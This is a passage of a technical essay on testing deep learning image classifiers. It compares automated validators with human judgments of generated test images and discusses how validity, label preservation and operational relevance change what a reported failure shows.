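The four meaningless pictures contained familiar textures and shapes that did not form any object. ImageNet is so varied that an autoencoder trained on it learns a huge number of these details and can reconstruct almost any arrangement of them. DAIV's anomaly set, which consisted of celebrity photographs, also shared many details with ImageNet, so the scores for the two sets overlapped and no threshold separated them well.

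Feature Perturbations used the same BigGAN as Sinvad, yet people recognised all 20 of its images and saw a pizza in every one, so the generative model alone does not explain Sinvad's worse results. Riccio and Tonella think the difference is probably because Feature Perturbations keeps the numbers inside the model within the range observed during training, while Sinvad does not.

Ten images are too few to estimate reliably how often Sinvad produces meaningless pictures. If people recognise 6 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of recognisable images runs from 26% to 88%. Maryam and colleagues generated 120 Sinvad images for ImageNet and collected new human judgments using a longer list of answers. On the images they held back for testing, the validators DAIV and SelfOracle agreed with people 78% and 76% of the time, compared with 60% for both on the original ten.

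The two papers describe SelfOracle's threshold inconsistently. Maryam and colleagues call their false-alarm rate of 0.01% a hundred times smaller than the original paper's, but that paper also gives 0.01%. SelfOracle's average agreement with people is almost identical in both papers, at 83% on MNIST and 76% on SVHN, so both probably used the same threshold.

### Why 78% agreement is a weak result

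The paper reports that the automated validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average, which it calls a good match. In their slides for the 2023 conference presentation, Riccio and Tonella give 75% for DAIV and 82% for SelfOracle.

However, most of the images were recognisable, so a validator can score well by accepting nearly everything. The slides also report that people considered 88% of the images valid. A program that accepted every image would agree with people 88% of the time, more often than either validator did. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, and their agreement rate of 87% is just the average share of images that people recognised.

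SelfOracle's higher score comes from the same effect. It rejected 107 recognisable images, about half as many as DAIV, but it also rejected fewer unrecognisable ones, 29 compared with DAIV's 40. DeepJanus generated all 29 from SVHN. Of the 65 unrecognisable images from the other combinations of tool and data set, SelfOracle rejected none and DAIV rejected 10.

Without those drawings, both validators rejected recognisable images more often than unrecognisable ones, so in this experiment a rejection did not indicate that people would find the image unrecognisable. DAIV rejected 22% of the recognisable images and 15% of the others, while SelfOracle rejected 8% and 0%. DeepXplore and DLFuzz on MNIST account for most of the wrong rejections, so a different mix of generators would change these percentages.

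The study's statistical test could miss such disagreements because it compared the number of images a validator accepted with the number people accepted. If people rejected ten images and the validator rejected ten different ones, the totals would match even though the two disagreed about twenty images.

### Clear digits with the wrong label

For Sinvad's SVHN images, the validators and people mostly agreed. Both validators accepted all 100 images, and people recognised a digit in 67 (90%) of the 74 on which they agreed with each other. But only about 6 of those 67 images (9%) still showed a 5. In the rest, people saw a different digit, such as a "1" that the paper prints as an example.

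The training data contain many clear 1s, so the validators would not be expected to reject another. Riccio and Tonella suspect that the lack of limits on Sinvad's search is the cause here, as with the meaningless pizzas.

Later results fit this explanation. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* also searched the latent space of a variational autoencoder for SVHN, but kept every number in the latent vector within the range seen during training. Of its 43 valid images, 15 (35%) kept their label, compared with 9% for Sinvad. Limits of this kind may help, but the classifier and search settings also differed, and most of the valid images still changed class.

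DLFuzz's result is more surprising because the tool adds only faint noise. People recognised 70 of its SVHN images but saw a 5 in only half of those. DeepXplore's changes are much more visible, yet 79% of its recognisable images kept their label.

One possible explanation is that the two tools succeed with different seeds. Faint noise may change the network's answer only when the seed was already an unclear 5, while a covered patch or a large change in brightness can also make the network fail on a clear one. The reported failures from DLFuzz would then include a larger share of digits that people would have misread even without the noise. The surveys, as the paper describes them, contained generated images and one attention check but no unaltered seeds, so they cannot show how many labels the noise changed and how many were doubtful from the start.

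### How the choice of property reorders the generators

The best generator on SVHN depends on which property is measured. The last column in the table multiplies the number of images that both assessors recognised by the share that kept the label. These products do not appear in the paper.

| Generator | Accepted by DAIV, of 100 | Accepted by SelfOracle, of 100 | Recognised by both people | Share of those that kept the label | True misclassifications |
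|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 51 | 99 | 52 | 79% | about 41 |
| DLFuzz | 100 | 100 | 70 | 50% | about 35 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 | 100 | 61 | 46% | about 28 |
| Sinvad | 100 | 100 | 67 | 9% | about 6 |
| DeepJanus | 0 | 1 | 46 | 9% | about 4 |

Sinvad and DLFuzz tie for first and DeepXplore comes fourth when the generators are ranked by DAIV's validity results. Ranking them by whether people recognise the images gives nearly the same order, with DLFuzz first, Sinvad second and DeepXplore fourth. DeepXplore comes first and Sinvad fourth when they are ranked by the number of true misclassifications. Sinvad made 67 recognisable images and DeepXplore made 52, but DeepXplore found nearly seven times as many true misclassifications as Sinvad.

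With 100 images per tool, the difference between 41 and 35 could easily be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that DeepXplore is better than DLFuzz. The gap between either tool and Sinvad is far too large to be due to chance.

Counting the images on which the assessors disagreed would not close this gap either. Sinvad had 26 of them, and even if all had kept their labels, it would have about 32 true misclassifications. That is still fewer than DeepXplore or DLFuzz has without counting its own disputed images. Feature Perturbations, which has 28 true misclassifications, could fall behind Sinvad.

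The order of the generators also changes on MNIST. DAIV accepted 97 images each from Sinvad and DeepJanus and 90 from Feature Perturbations, but only 37 from DLFuzz and 35 from DeepXplore. The same multiplication gives about 98 true misclassifications for DLFuzz, 89 for DeepJanus, 69 for DeepXplore, 56 for Sinvad and 50 for Feature Perturbations. DLFuzz moves from fourth place to first, and only DeepJanus ranks in the top two by both measures.

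#### Filtering with DAIV first

A tester might combine the properties by discarding every image that DAIV rejects and asking people about the rest. On SVHN, this would remove many of DeepXplore's best tests. DeepXplore had 52 recognisable images, 11 of which had lost their label, leaving 41 true misclassifications. DAIV accepted 21 of the 52, so between 10 and 21 true misclassifications would remain. DLFuzz would keep all 35 of its true misclassifications and Feature Perturbations would keep 27 or 28, so DeepXplore would drop from first place to third.

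The loss would be greater on MNIST. DeepXplore and DLFuzz together found about 167 true misclassifications there, and DAIV would remove at least 117 of them but none of the 18 unrecognisable images from DeepXplore. Filtering with DAIV would save people some work, but mainly by discarding images they could read.

### What the experiment did not measure

The experiment did not measure operational relevance. None of the classifiers belonged to a product with a written operational design domain, and the researchers had no sample of images from actual use. DeepXplore and DLFuzz found the most true misclassifications on SVHN, but they might produce fewer of the failures that a user would meet if pixel changes like theirs are rare outside attacks, as the researchers suggest. Counting only operationally relevant failures could change the ranking of the generators again.

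The study also did not report whether the network's answer matched the label people gave to the 282 images in which they saw a class other than the seed's. Readers therefore cannot tell which of these images are false failures and which are real mistakes by the network.

The ranking on SVHN depends heavily on these answers if a tester counts every wrong answer on a recognisable image, whatever the seed was. DeepXplore would then have 41 to 52 failures, DLFuzz 35 to 70, Feature Perturbations 28 to 61, Sinvad 6 to 67, and DeepJanus 4 to 46. The published figures cannot narrow these ranges, but the SVHN surveys asked people which digit they saw, so comparing their answers with the network's would settle most cases without a new survey.

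## Automated substitutes for human recognition

DAIV and SelfOracle learn only from the classifier's training images, so their verdicts need not agree with people's. Researchers have designed newer validators to imitate human judgment. They have trained some on images that people had already accepted or rejected. They have also prompted multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, to classify each image as valid or invalid.

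### Sharing the work with a person

HiL-TV, which Ghobari and colleagues built in 2025, calculates 13 measures for each pair of original and altered images. Some compare pixels, such as the mean squared difference and visual information fidelity (VIF), while others compare features from an existing image network. One is an autoencoder's error on the altered image. A small classifier, such as a random forest, then uses these measures to predict whether a person would accept the pair.

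The work is divided between this classifier and a person:

1. The person labels a first batch of pairs as valid or invalid, and the program trains the classifier on them.
2. The classifier predicts a verdict for every remaining pair. The program keeps each prediction whose confidence reaches a chosen threshold.
3. The person labels a few of the pairs that are left, which the program picks at random.
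4. The program retrains the classifier on all the verdicts so far and returns to step 2, until no pairs are left.

The retraining includes the classifier's own confident predictions, so an early mistake can affect later ones.

Ghobari and colleagues tested HiL-TV on two collections. For the first, SmartInside AI took 847 photographs of equipment on South Korean utility poles and used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow at three intensities each. Two trained labellers rejected images with distortions, missing equipment or invented objects. The company's experts then rejected any image in which a defect had vanished or a new one had appeared. The researchers dropped the images on which the labellers disagreed, which left 6,493 pairs, of which 54.2% were valid. The second collection has 1,574 pairs from Hu and colleagues' survey about cars. A pair is valid if people gave the same answer,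 "car" or "not car", for both images, as they did for 80.7% of the pairs.

The researchers ran 720 configurations on each collection. The table shows the configurations that reached 96% and 99% accuracy with the least human work. The last column follows from the other two and does not appear in the paper.

| Collection | Overall accuracy | Pairs labelled by a person | Classifier's accuracy on the rest |
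|---|---|---|---|
| Power equipment | 96% | 19.5% | 95.0% |
| Power equipment | 99% | 43.0% | 98.2% |
| Cars | 96% | 48.8% | 92.2% |
| Cars | 99% | 82.1% | 94.4% |

Overall accuracy includes the pairs that the person labelled. Those verdicts are always correct, because the researchers used stored answers in place of a live person. The wrong verdicts in the first row, 4% of the total, must therefore all be among the 80.5% of pairs that the classifier labelled, so its error rate on those pairs is 5%. A tester with new images would also not know in advance which of the 720 configurations works best.

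Accepting every power equipment pair would be right only 54.2% of the time, so HiL-TV learned something useful there. The car images leave less room for improvement. If people labelled a random 48.8% of them and a program accepted the rest, about 90% of the verdicts would be correct, compared with HiL-TV's 96%.

With the same number of human labels, using all 13 measures raised average accuracy by 4.6% over VIF alone and by 15% over the autoencoder's error alone. The loop added another 7.5%, partly because the person labels the pairs the classifier is unsure about and leaves it the easier ones. The versions without a loop had to handle a random mixture of easy and hard pairs.

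On the power equipment photographs, the autoencoder's error had almost no correlation with the human verdicts (0.02), while the similarity between the two images' features had a correlation of 0.78. Ghobari and colleagues think the autoencoder did badly mainly because they had not adapted its architecture to these photographs. On the tiny car images, no measure had a correlation stronger than 0.28 in either direction, which may explain why people had to label so many more of them.

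### DeepNaqqal: learning from the image alone

DeepNaqqal, which Maryam and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses a separate validator for each data set to label generated images "valid" or "invalid". They trained the MNIST and SVHN validators on crowd workers' verdicts from the 2022 experiment, and the ImageNet validator on their own survey of 480 images. Once trained, the validators need neither an original for comparison nor a person.

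Training a large network from scratch on so few labelled images would probably have failed, so Maryam and colleagues used transfer learning, which adapts a network that has already learned another task. They replaced the final layer of VGG16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, with one that has only two outputs, one for each possible verdict. They trained only the new part of the network. The rest supplied features, such as shapes and textures, that VGG16 had learned from ordinary photographs.

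Unrecognisable images are scarce, so the program makes extra training examples. If a generator has too few valid or invalid images, the program copies some of them and crops the copies, rotates them slightly, or slightly changes their colour and sharpness. It keeps a copy only if the classifier under test still misclassifies it, and gives it the original's verdict. Nobody checks whether people would still give that verdict, so the method depends on small changes preserving validity, much as test generators depend on them preserving the label.

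Maryam and colleagues tested DeepNaqqal in three ways:

- In the mixed split, they trained it on 70% of the images from all generators and tested it on the other 30%.
- To test it within one generator, they made the same split using only that generator's images.
- To test it on an unfamiliar generator, they trained it on images from all the others.

They repeated each experiment seven times and averaged the results. Accuracy is the share of images on which a validator agrees with people.

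### Asking a language model

Maryam and colleagues also tested three multimodal language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, and the open model LLaVA. They gave each model an image and a description of what counts as valid for the data set, then asked for a yes-or-no verdict. The temperature, which controls randomness, was set to zero. They included no labelled examples because, in preliminary trials, the models had repeated the examples' labels regardless of the new image.

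The table gives the results for the mixed split. The last row is the accuracy of a program that accepts every image. It is not from the paper but was calculated from the counts that Riccio and Tonella published.

| Validator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 0.980 | 0.859 | 0.961 |
| DAIV | 0.677 | 0.701 | 0.947 |
| SelfOracle | 0.834 | 0.759 | 0.939 |
| DeepSVDD | 0.826 | 0.792 | 0.684 |
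| LLaVA | 0.667 | 0.610 | 0.867 |
| GPT-4o | 0.777 | 0.682 | 0.896 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.782 | 0.752 | 0.922 |
| Accepting everything (calculated) | 0.960 | 0.809 | – |

The language models did worst where an image was readable but unusual. People agreed on 99 of the DLFuzz images from MNIST and recognised a digit in all of them. GPT-5.1 accepted only 26 of these and GPT-4o only 46. LLaVA accepted 95, but it rejected more than half of Sinvad's MNIST digits, all of which people could read.

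The wording of the request may explain some of these rejections. The crowd workers were asked which digit they saw, while the models were asked whether the image was a plausible example of its kind. A digit covered in faint noise is easy to read but may not look like a plausible scan. Asking the models to name the digit, with "none" as an option, would have been closer to the survey.

GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, and newer models may do better. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) tested how well models assess AI-generated images, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored higher overall than the best human participant. However, that task differs from judging semantic validity, which depends on what people recognise. A model that finds flaws people overlook could agree with them less.

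### What accuracy means when most images are valid

The baseline in the last row of the table comes from the 2022 experiment, in which people recognised 459 of the 478 MNIST images on which they agreed and 296 of the 366 SVHN images. The figures also apply to the mixed split's test set, which keeps the same proportions.

On both data sets, DeepNaqqal is the only one of the seven validators to beat this baseline of accepting everything. On MNIST, it leads SelfOracle by 14.6 percentage points but the baseline by only 2. On SVHN, it leads DeepSVDD by 6.7 points and the baseline by 5.

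Those gains amount to about three of the roughly 143 MNIST test images and five or six of the 110 from SVHN. The gains also depend on VGG16. When Maryam and colleagues built the SVHN validator from the smaller network they were testing, its accuracy was 0.769, below the baseline.

The paper does not report how many ImageNet images were valid, so the baseline for that data set is uncertain. DAIV accepted all 80 ImageNet images in the 2022 experiment. If it also accepted all the new ones, its accuracy of 0.947 is the baseline, and DeepNaqqal improves on it by 1.4 points.

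#### Familiar and unfamiliar generators

The next table compares DeepNaqqal's accuracy within one generator with its accuracy on an unfamiliar one. The baseline uses all of a generator's images, but the tests within one generator used 30% of them, so the baseline is only approximate for those tests.

| Data set and generator | Accepting everything (calculated) | Trained on the same generator | Trained on the other generators |
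|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DeepXplore | 0.806 | 0.980 | 0.843 |
| MNIST, DLFuzz | 1.000 | – | 1.000 |
| MNIST, Sinvad | 1.000 | – | 0.979 |
| MNIST, Feature Perturbations | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| MNIST, DeepJanus | 1.000 | – | 0.988 |
| **MNIST, average** | **0.959** | **0.990** | **0.960** |
| SVHN, DeepXplore | 0.765 | 0.908 | 0.868 |
| SVHN, DLFuzz | 0.959 | 0.929 | 0.849 |
| SVHN, Sinvad | 0.905 | 0.919 | 0.826 |
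| SVHN, Feature Perturbations | 0.813 | 0.801 | 0.817 |
| SVHN, DeepJanus | 0.605 | 0.944 | 0.737 |
| **SVHN, average** | **0.810** | **0.900** | **0.819** |

DeepNaqqal works best when its training data includes examples of the damage a generator typically causes. After training on house numbers redrawn by DeepJanus, it matched human judgments on 94% of new ones, compared with 61% for a baseline that accepts every image. When the training images came only from other generators, agreement fell to 74%. A team that regularly uses one generator could therefore benefit from labelling a few dozen of its images.

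For an unfamiliar generator, DeepNaqqal's average gain over accepting every image is 0.1 points on MNIST and 1 point on SVHN. The SVHN average combines clear gains on images from DeepXplore and DeepJanus with clear losses on those from DLFuzz and Sinvad. DeepNaqqal's verdicts differed from people's on about 11 of the 73 DLFuzz images. Only 3 of the 73 were unrecognisable, so it must have rejected at least 8 that people could recognise.

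DAIV, SelfOracle and DeepSVDD outperform DeepNaqqal on DLFuzz and Sinvad, which Maryam and colleagues see as a sign that the validators complement one another. But all three have accuracies of 0.959 on DLFuzz and 0.905 on Sinvad, the same as a validator that accepts every image would have. DAIV and SelfOracle did accept all of these images in the 2022 experiment, which explains their advantage.

The MNIST results provide little evidence of how well DeepNaqqal handles unfamiliar damage. Of the 19 unrecognisable digits, 18 came from DeepXplore and one from Feature Perturbations. The other three generators produced none, so the tests on them can show only whether DeepNaqqal wrongly rejects recognisable digits. When DeepXplore is the unfamiliar generator, the training set has only one unrecognisable digit, plus altered copies of it. DeepNaqqal's accuracy in that test is 0.843, above the baseline's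 0.806 but slightly below GPT-5.1's 0.849.

On ImageNet, DeepNaqqal averaged 0.929 on unfamiliar generators and DAIV averaged 0.939. Two of the four generators, DLFuzz and Feature Perturbations, had produced only valid images, so a validator that accepted every image would score perfectly on them. Sinvad's images were the hardest, and both DeepNaqqal and DAIV scored 0.773 on them.

### The share of invalid images caught

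A tester uses a validator to remove invalid images, and accuracy does not show how many it removes. If v is the share of images that are valid, a the share of valid images that the validator accepts, and c the share of invalid images that it catches, then

accuracy = v·a + (1 − v)·c.

A validator that accepts every input has an accuracy equal to the share of inputs that are valid, which is 0.809 on SVHN. DeepNaqqal's accuracy there is 0.859. It could have reached this by accepting every valid image and catching only 26% of the invalid ones, or by catching every invalid image but wrongly rejecting 17% of the valid ones. On MNIST, its accuracy of 0.980 means that it caught at least about half of the unrecognisable digits.

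A validator that accepts an invalid image wastes a developer's time, but the developer can see the problem and discard the image. Rejecting a valid image is harder to correct, because the failure the image revealed disappears from the results and probably nobody will look at it again.

In the 2022 experiment, SelfOracle had an accuracy of 83% on MNIST but detected none of the unrecognisable digits. On SVHN, DAIV was less accurate than SelfOracle but detected more of the images that a tester wants to remove.

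The same problem affects automated judges of other image properties. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) used an automatic judge to look for signs of particular values in generated images. For one kind of value, the judge agreed with people on 75% of 40 verdicts, the same rate as answering "no" every time, but found none of the ten cases that people had identified.

Ghobari and colleagues report precision and recall, but these do not solve this problem if "valid" is the positive class. Precision is then the share of accepted images that are valid, and recall is the share of valid images that the validator accepts. HiL-TV averages 96.7% precision and 99.5% recall, which is impressive for collections in which 19% and 46% of the pairs are invalid. On MNIST, though, a program that accepted every image would have 96.0% precision and 100% recall.

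Another option is to correct for chance. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), in which a Gemini model graded the output of other models, reports a chance-corrected score as well as its raw agreement with people, which was 66.5% for images. Cohen's κ, a common score of this kind, is

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C),

where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected if both sides gave their verdicts independently, at the same rates as before. Accepting everything always has a κ of 0. A single score still combines the two kinds of mistake, so testers should also report a and c separately.

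A reliable estimate of c requires many invalid images. The MNIST test set in the mixed split has about six. If a validator catches three of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 12% to 88%. Repeating the experiment with new splits helps only a little, because every split draws on the same 19 invalid images.

The scarcity of invalid images also affects Maryam and colleagues' finding that DeepNaqqal needs little training data. Its accuracy fell by only 1.4 points when it was trained on a tenth of the MNIST training set, or about 33 images. That set would include just one or two unrecognisable digits before the program added copies. When 96% of the images are valid, a validator can miss most of the invalid ones and still have high accuracy.

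### The label and the conditions of use

DeepNaqqal has no information about the seed, so it cannot check whether the label has changed. In the 2022 experiment, people recognised 296 SVHN images but assigned the seed's class to only about 114 of them. A validator that accepted exactly the images that people recognised would therefore pass all 296, even though fewer than four in ten had kept their label.

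A survey could instead ask whether each image matches its label. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, two assessors saw each image with its source class and answered the question, "Is this image a valid example of this class?" A validator trained on such answers, and given the class as well as the image, could learn to reject an image that looks like a 6 when its source class is 5.

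HiL-TV partly addresses lost defects, because SmartInside AI's experts rejected images in which a defect had vanished. But most of its measures summarise the whole image, so they may miss the loss of a crack in an insulator, which may cover only a few pixels. Its reported accuracy combines lost defects with bad weather effects, so it does not show how many lost defects the classifier caught.

A validator could instead name the class it recognises, but it would then be a classifier for the same task as the network under test, and its mistakes would become wrong expected labels. In *AI for the Routine, Humans for the Complex*, Amini, Sabetzadeh and Nejati (2025) propose a labelling method that leaves the difficult cases to people. They note that training can tolerate a moderate number of wrong labels, and treat testing as needing more care.

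These validators also do not learn operational relevance. DeepNaqqal would probably accept a readable digit with faint noise even if no scanner could produce that noise, and reject a black frame from a failed camera even though a deployed system may receive one. HiL-TV's classifier has no information about where the software will be used, so it would accept a realistic snowstorm in a test of software for Singapore, where it does not snow.

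## What a failure shows under each combination of properties

What a failure shows depends on which of the four properties the input has and on what the tester wants to claim. For example, if inspection software misses a power line defect in a generated image of a snowstorm, the mistake matters to a company in Canada but hardly at all to one in Singapore.

### The combinations

Four properties, each present or absent, give 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Four of these are impossible when people assign the labels, because an input cannot keep its seed's label if people recognise nothing in it. The table covers ten of the remaining twelve. Most examples concern the digit reader for paper forms, with a handwritten 5 as the seed. "Likely" means a validator would probably accept the input.

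| Likely under the training data? | Recognisable? | Label kept? | Within the conditions of use? | Example | What a reported failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A slightly slanted 5 | A fault on ordinary input |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | A 5 on grey recycled paper, if the company accepts any paper | A gap in the training data |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | The same picture, if the company accepts only white paper | A missing rejection, not poor accuracy |
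| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | A stop sign in snow, for a car trained on all weather but approved only for snow-free roads | A real mistake, but the car should not have been driving itself |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | A 5 redrawn as a clean 6 | Nothing if the network answers "6"; otherwise a fault |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | A 5 redrawn as a 6 on grey paper | Nothing if the network answers "6"; otherwise a gap in the training data |
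| Yes | No | No | Yes | An empty box on a form, scanned as plain black | The system needs a way to report that there is no digit |
| No | No | No | Yes | A digit crossed out so heavily that nobody can read it | The system needs a way to ask for help |
| Yes | No | No | No | Familiar textures that form no object | A weakness in the validator |
| No | No | No | No | Random static | Nothing about accuracy |

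The two missing combinations cover inputs that have changed class and also lie outside the conditions of use. A tester would correct their labels first and then treat them like other inputs outside those conditions.

The two grey forms are the same picture, but the right repair depends on which paper the company accepts. If it accepts any paper, the developers should collect examples on grey paper and retrain the network. If it accepts only white paper, they need a check that sends grey forms to a clerk, and a more accurate network is optional. A tester who records both failures only as misclassifications hides this difference.

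### Matching the properties to a claim

Different tests need different sets of properties. The table lists six claims a tester might want to make and, for each, the filters that would remove useful evidence.

| Claim | What the inputs need | Optional | Filters that remove useful tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network withstands small changes | Label preservation | Operational relevance | Likelihood |
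| The network meets a requirement | The features that the requirement names | Likelihood; a seed | Likelihood, if the features are rare |
| The network fails at a certain rate in use | Sampling from use, and correct labels | Likelihood; a seed | Any filter that removes inputs users meet |
| The tests cover the system's behaviour | Operational relevance | Label preservation | Likelihood |
| The system resists an attacker | Whatever the attacker's aim requires | Likelihood | Likelihood; frequency in past use; sometimes recognisability |
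| The system detects unsuitable inputs | Both suitable and unsuitable inputs | Label preservation | Any filter for the property that the detector checks |

#### Robustness to small changes

A network that gives a new answer because the correct class has changed is not fragile, so this claim needs label preservation. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, define local robustness as the probability that the network gives the correct label y to an input from a small region η around a seed:

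R_local(η, y) = Pr(f(x) = y | x ∈ η).

They choose the size of the region using an observation called r-separation, which is that images of different classes in real image collections are at least some distance 2r apart. A region of radius r around one image then contains no image of another class from the collection. However, the observation concerns existing images, and the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered by hand show that a generated image can lie between them.

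For the whole network, Huang and colleagues weight each region by the probability p(η) that an input falls in it:

R_global = Σ p(η) R_local(η, y).

This is a weighted average, like the probability of failure, but Huang and colleagues estimate the weights from the training images. The result therefore describes robustness in use only if those images resemble the ones the network receives in use.

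A filter based on likelihood can discard many true misclassifications here. In Riccio and Tonella's experiment, DAIV would have removed most of those that the two pixel-changing tools found on MNIST.

#### Conformity to a requirement

*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) generates tests from written requirements instead of seeds. Each requirement has a precondition, which describes the input, and a postcondition, which limits the output. One requirement, based on a Virginia traffic law against following too closely, is that the network shall not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane. The law requires a distance of more than 10 metres and may also require braking, so any network that breaks this requirement also breaks the law.

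The tests come from an image generator fine-tuned on training images that satisfy the precondition. They have no seed, and therefore no label to preserve, but each picture must satisfy the precondition. Filtering the tests by likelihood is questionable because Mozumder and colleagues deliberately chose rare combinations for digits and faces, such as a very thick 7, that appear in under 1% of the data.

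Researchers checked 30 randomly chosen failures by hand from each of the ten cases where fewer than 90% of the tests passed. All 300 images looked realistic to the assessors, but the 30 failures for one requirement were all false alarms. That requirement was for the network to accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was within 10 metres ahead in its lane. All 30 images showed a vehicle closer than that, so the requirement did not apply.

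Mozumder and colleagues report a false positive rate of 11.3% for this requirement, as a share of all tests, including those that passed. Every failure they examined was a false positive. They then retrained the image generator without pictures of vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead, and only one of 1,000 new tests failed, also a false positive.

A failure can also point to a fault in the requirement. One requirement was for the network to slow down whenever a red or yellow light controlled its lane. The failing images showed a red light, but it was far down the road. Mozumder and colleagues suggest that a developer might add a distance limit to the requirement, such as 25 metres, rather than change the network.

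#### Failure probability in use

Estimating failure probability requires inputs sampled according to the operational profile, or weights that correct for sampling from a different distribution. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) points out that ordinary accuracy testing assumes the test set represents the profile.

Filtering the sample can distort the estimated failure rate. Suppose testers draw 1,000 images from use and the network misclassifies 40, a failure rate of 4%. A validator then rejects 50 of the images as unlikely, including 25 of the misclassified ones. The remaining 15 failures in 950 images give a rate of 1.6%, although users will still encounter inputs like the rejected ones.

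Sampling from use finds faults slowly, however. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) notes that if a system is highly reliable, nearly all tests that imitate expected inputs will pass. It also cites results for ordinary software in which testers exposed failures and estimated reliability together, so a team doesn't always have to choose between the two.

#### Coverage of behaviour

To support a claim that tests reach every part of the operational design domain, the inputs have to belong to that domain, but they don't have to keep a seed's label or make the network fail. A 5 changed into a clear 6 tests the digit reader as well as any other 6 if the tester corrects its label before judging the answer. A likelihood filter could leave rare combinations of conditions untested, such as a damaged sign in fog and low light.

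Neuron coverage is harder to interpret because unsuitable inputs can also raise it. Dola and colleagues propose putting a detector in front of the network. They expect that higher coverage of both the detector and the network would then indicate a better test set, as higher coverage does in ordinary software.

#### Defence against an attacker

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish five sets of rules that an attacker might have to follow:

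- **Indistinguishable change:** people must not be able to tell the altered input from the original. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real case that required this.
- **Content-preserving change:** the original content must survive. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture heavily, as long as viewers can still enjoy the fight.
- **Non-suspicious input:** anything that people would take for a real input, such as a disguise that looks like an ordinary face.
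- **Content-constrained input:** anything that carries the necessary content, such as a new spam picture containing an advertisement.
- **Unconstrained input:** anything at all, such as whatever unlocks a stolen phone.

Label preservation is a sensible condition only for the two kinds of change, because only they start from a given input. Even recognisability can be the wrong condition. Gilmer and colleagues describe earlier work on sounds that people could not understand but that voice assistants executed as commands. A tester who discarded unintelligible recordings would miss this attack. Likelihood and past frequency are poor guides because the attacker chooses the inputs.

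Riccio and Tonella consider pixel-changing tools more relevant to security testing than to functional testing. That comparison seems right, but attackers can do much more than add faint noise, so a network that passes every noise test may still be easy to attack. Gilmer and colleagues observe that knocking over a stop sign is easier than altering it subtly and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

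#### Detection of unsuitable inputs

Testers of a detector need both inputs it should accept and inputs it should reject, so they must first decide what "unsuitable" means. A detector of unlikely inputs is correct to reject a 5 on grey paper, but for a company that accepts grey forms, the rejection is a false alarm.

Random static is a useful test here, though probably an easy one. In *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) look for harder cases, in which the detector accepts an input although the network's output is spurious. Their detector represents the training data as a set of boxes in feature space. Suppose two features each range from 0 to 1 and always rise together in the training data. A box that covers both ranges also contains the point where the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, although no training example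 came near it. Cheng and colleagues search for such corners so that testers can try them first.

### Should testers discard failures on unlikely inputs?

Dola and colleagues argue for discarding unlikely inputs because there is no assurance about them, and also because developers may stop using test generators if they have to sort through too many useless failures. Huang and colleagues add that failures users will rarely encounter use up a testing budget that could have gone to more common ones. Berend and colleagues say such errors may reflect missing training data rather than a poor model.

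*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) treats missing training data as a source of danger. In its example, a car meets a road sign that requires it to stop, but the network's training data contained no similar sign. If the network doesn't recognise the sign, the car may drive on. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also requires stopping, the car stops and no harm follows. The sign is unlikely under the training data in both cases, so a tester can't use likelihood to determine which mistake is dangerous.

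Abrecht and colleagues describe risk as exposure multiplied by severity. Suppose one situation occurs once in 1,000 drives and causes one unit of harm, while another occurs once in a million drives and causes 1,000 units. Both have an expected harm of 0.001 units per drive. Abrecht and colleagues also say that the safety standard ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to check that the remaining risk from unknown situations is acceptable, and to keep monitoring vehicles in use for new risks.

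The argument from limited budgets still has some force. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) distinguishes operational testing from debug testing, which simply looks for failures. When resources are limited, operational testers concentrate on the bugs that users meet most often. But the paper also gives two reasons for debug testing. A precise operational profile may not be available, and testers need to find rare bugs in systems that must be highly reliable.

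Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "unlikely". A validator estimates how likely an input is under the training data, while the argument about wasted effort depends on how rare the input is in use. A 5 on grey paper can be unlikely under the training data and still arrive every day. A tester would need evidence about the forms customers send to discard it as a waste of effort, and the validator does not provide that evidence.

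If a detector keeps unlikely inputs away from the network, discarding them is easier to defend, since the network would never have to classify them. They are still useful as tests, because the car has to stop even if the detector flags the unfamiliar sign, and testers need the picture to check that it does. Without a detector, a failure should count against the system whenever the input has a correct answer and could occur in use. A tester with little time can rank such failures by exposure and severity. An input's low likelihood is still worth recording, because it suggests that developers should collect more data before they redesign the network.

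### A hundred reported failures

All the numbers in this example are invented. A generator starts from handwritten digits and reports 100 failures of the digit reader. Two careful assessors agree about every image, and a scanner specialist judges which images a working scanner could produce from a permitted form.

| Check | Set aside | Left | What the remaining count supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | The network's answer differs from the seed's label on 100 generated images |
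| Do people recognise a digit? | 12 | 88 | 88 of the images have a correct class |
| Is it still the seed's digit? | 26 | 62 | The network misclassified 62 altered digits |
| Could a permitted form and a working scanner produce it? | 17 | 45 | The network can misread at least 45 images that it should be able to read |
| Does the validator accept it as likely? | 14 | 31 | 31 of those 45 resemble the training data, according to the validator |

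Guo and colleagues found in their survey of coverage-guided testing that the most common measure of a generator is the number of error-revealing inputs it produces within a given budget. A paper that used this measure without further checks would report 100 such inputs.

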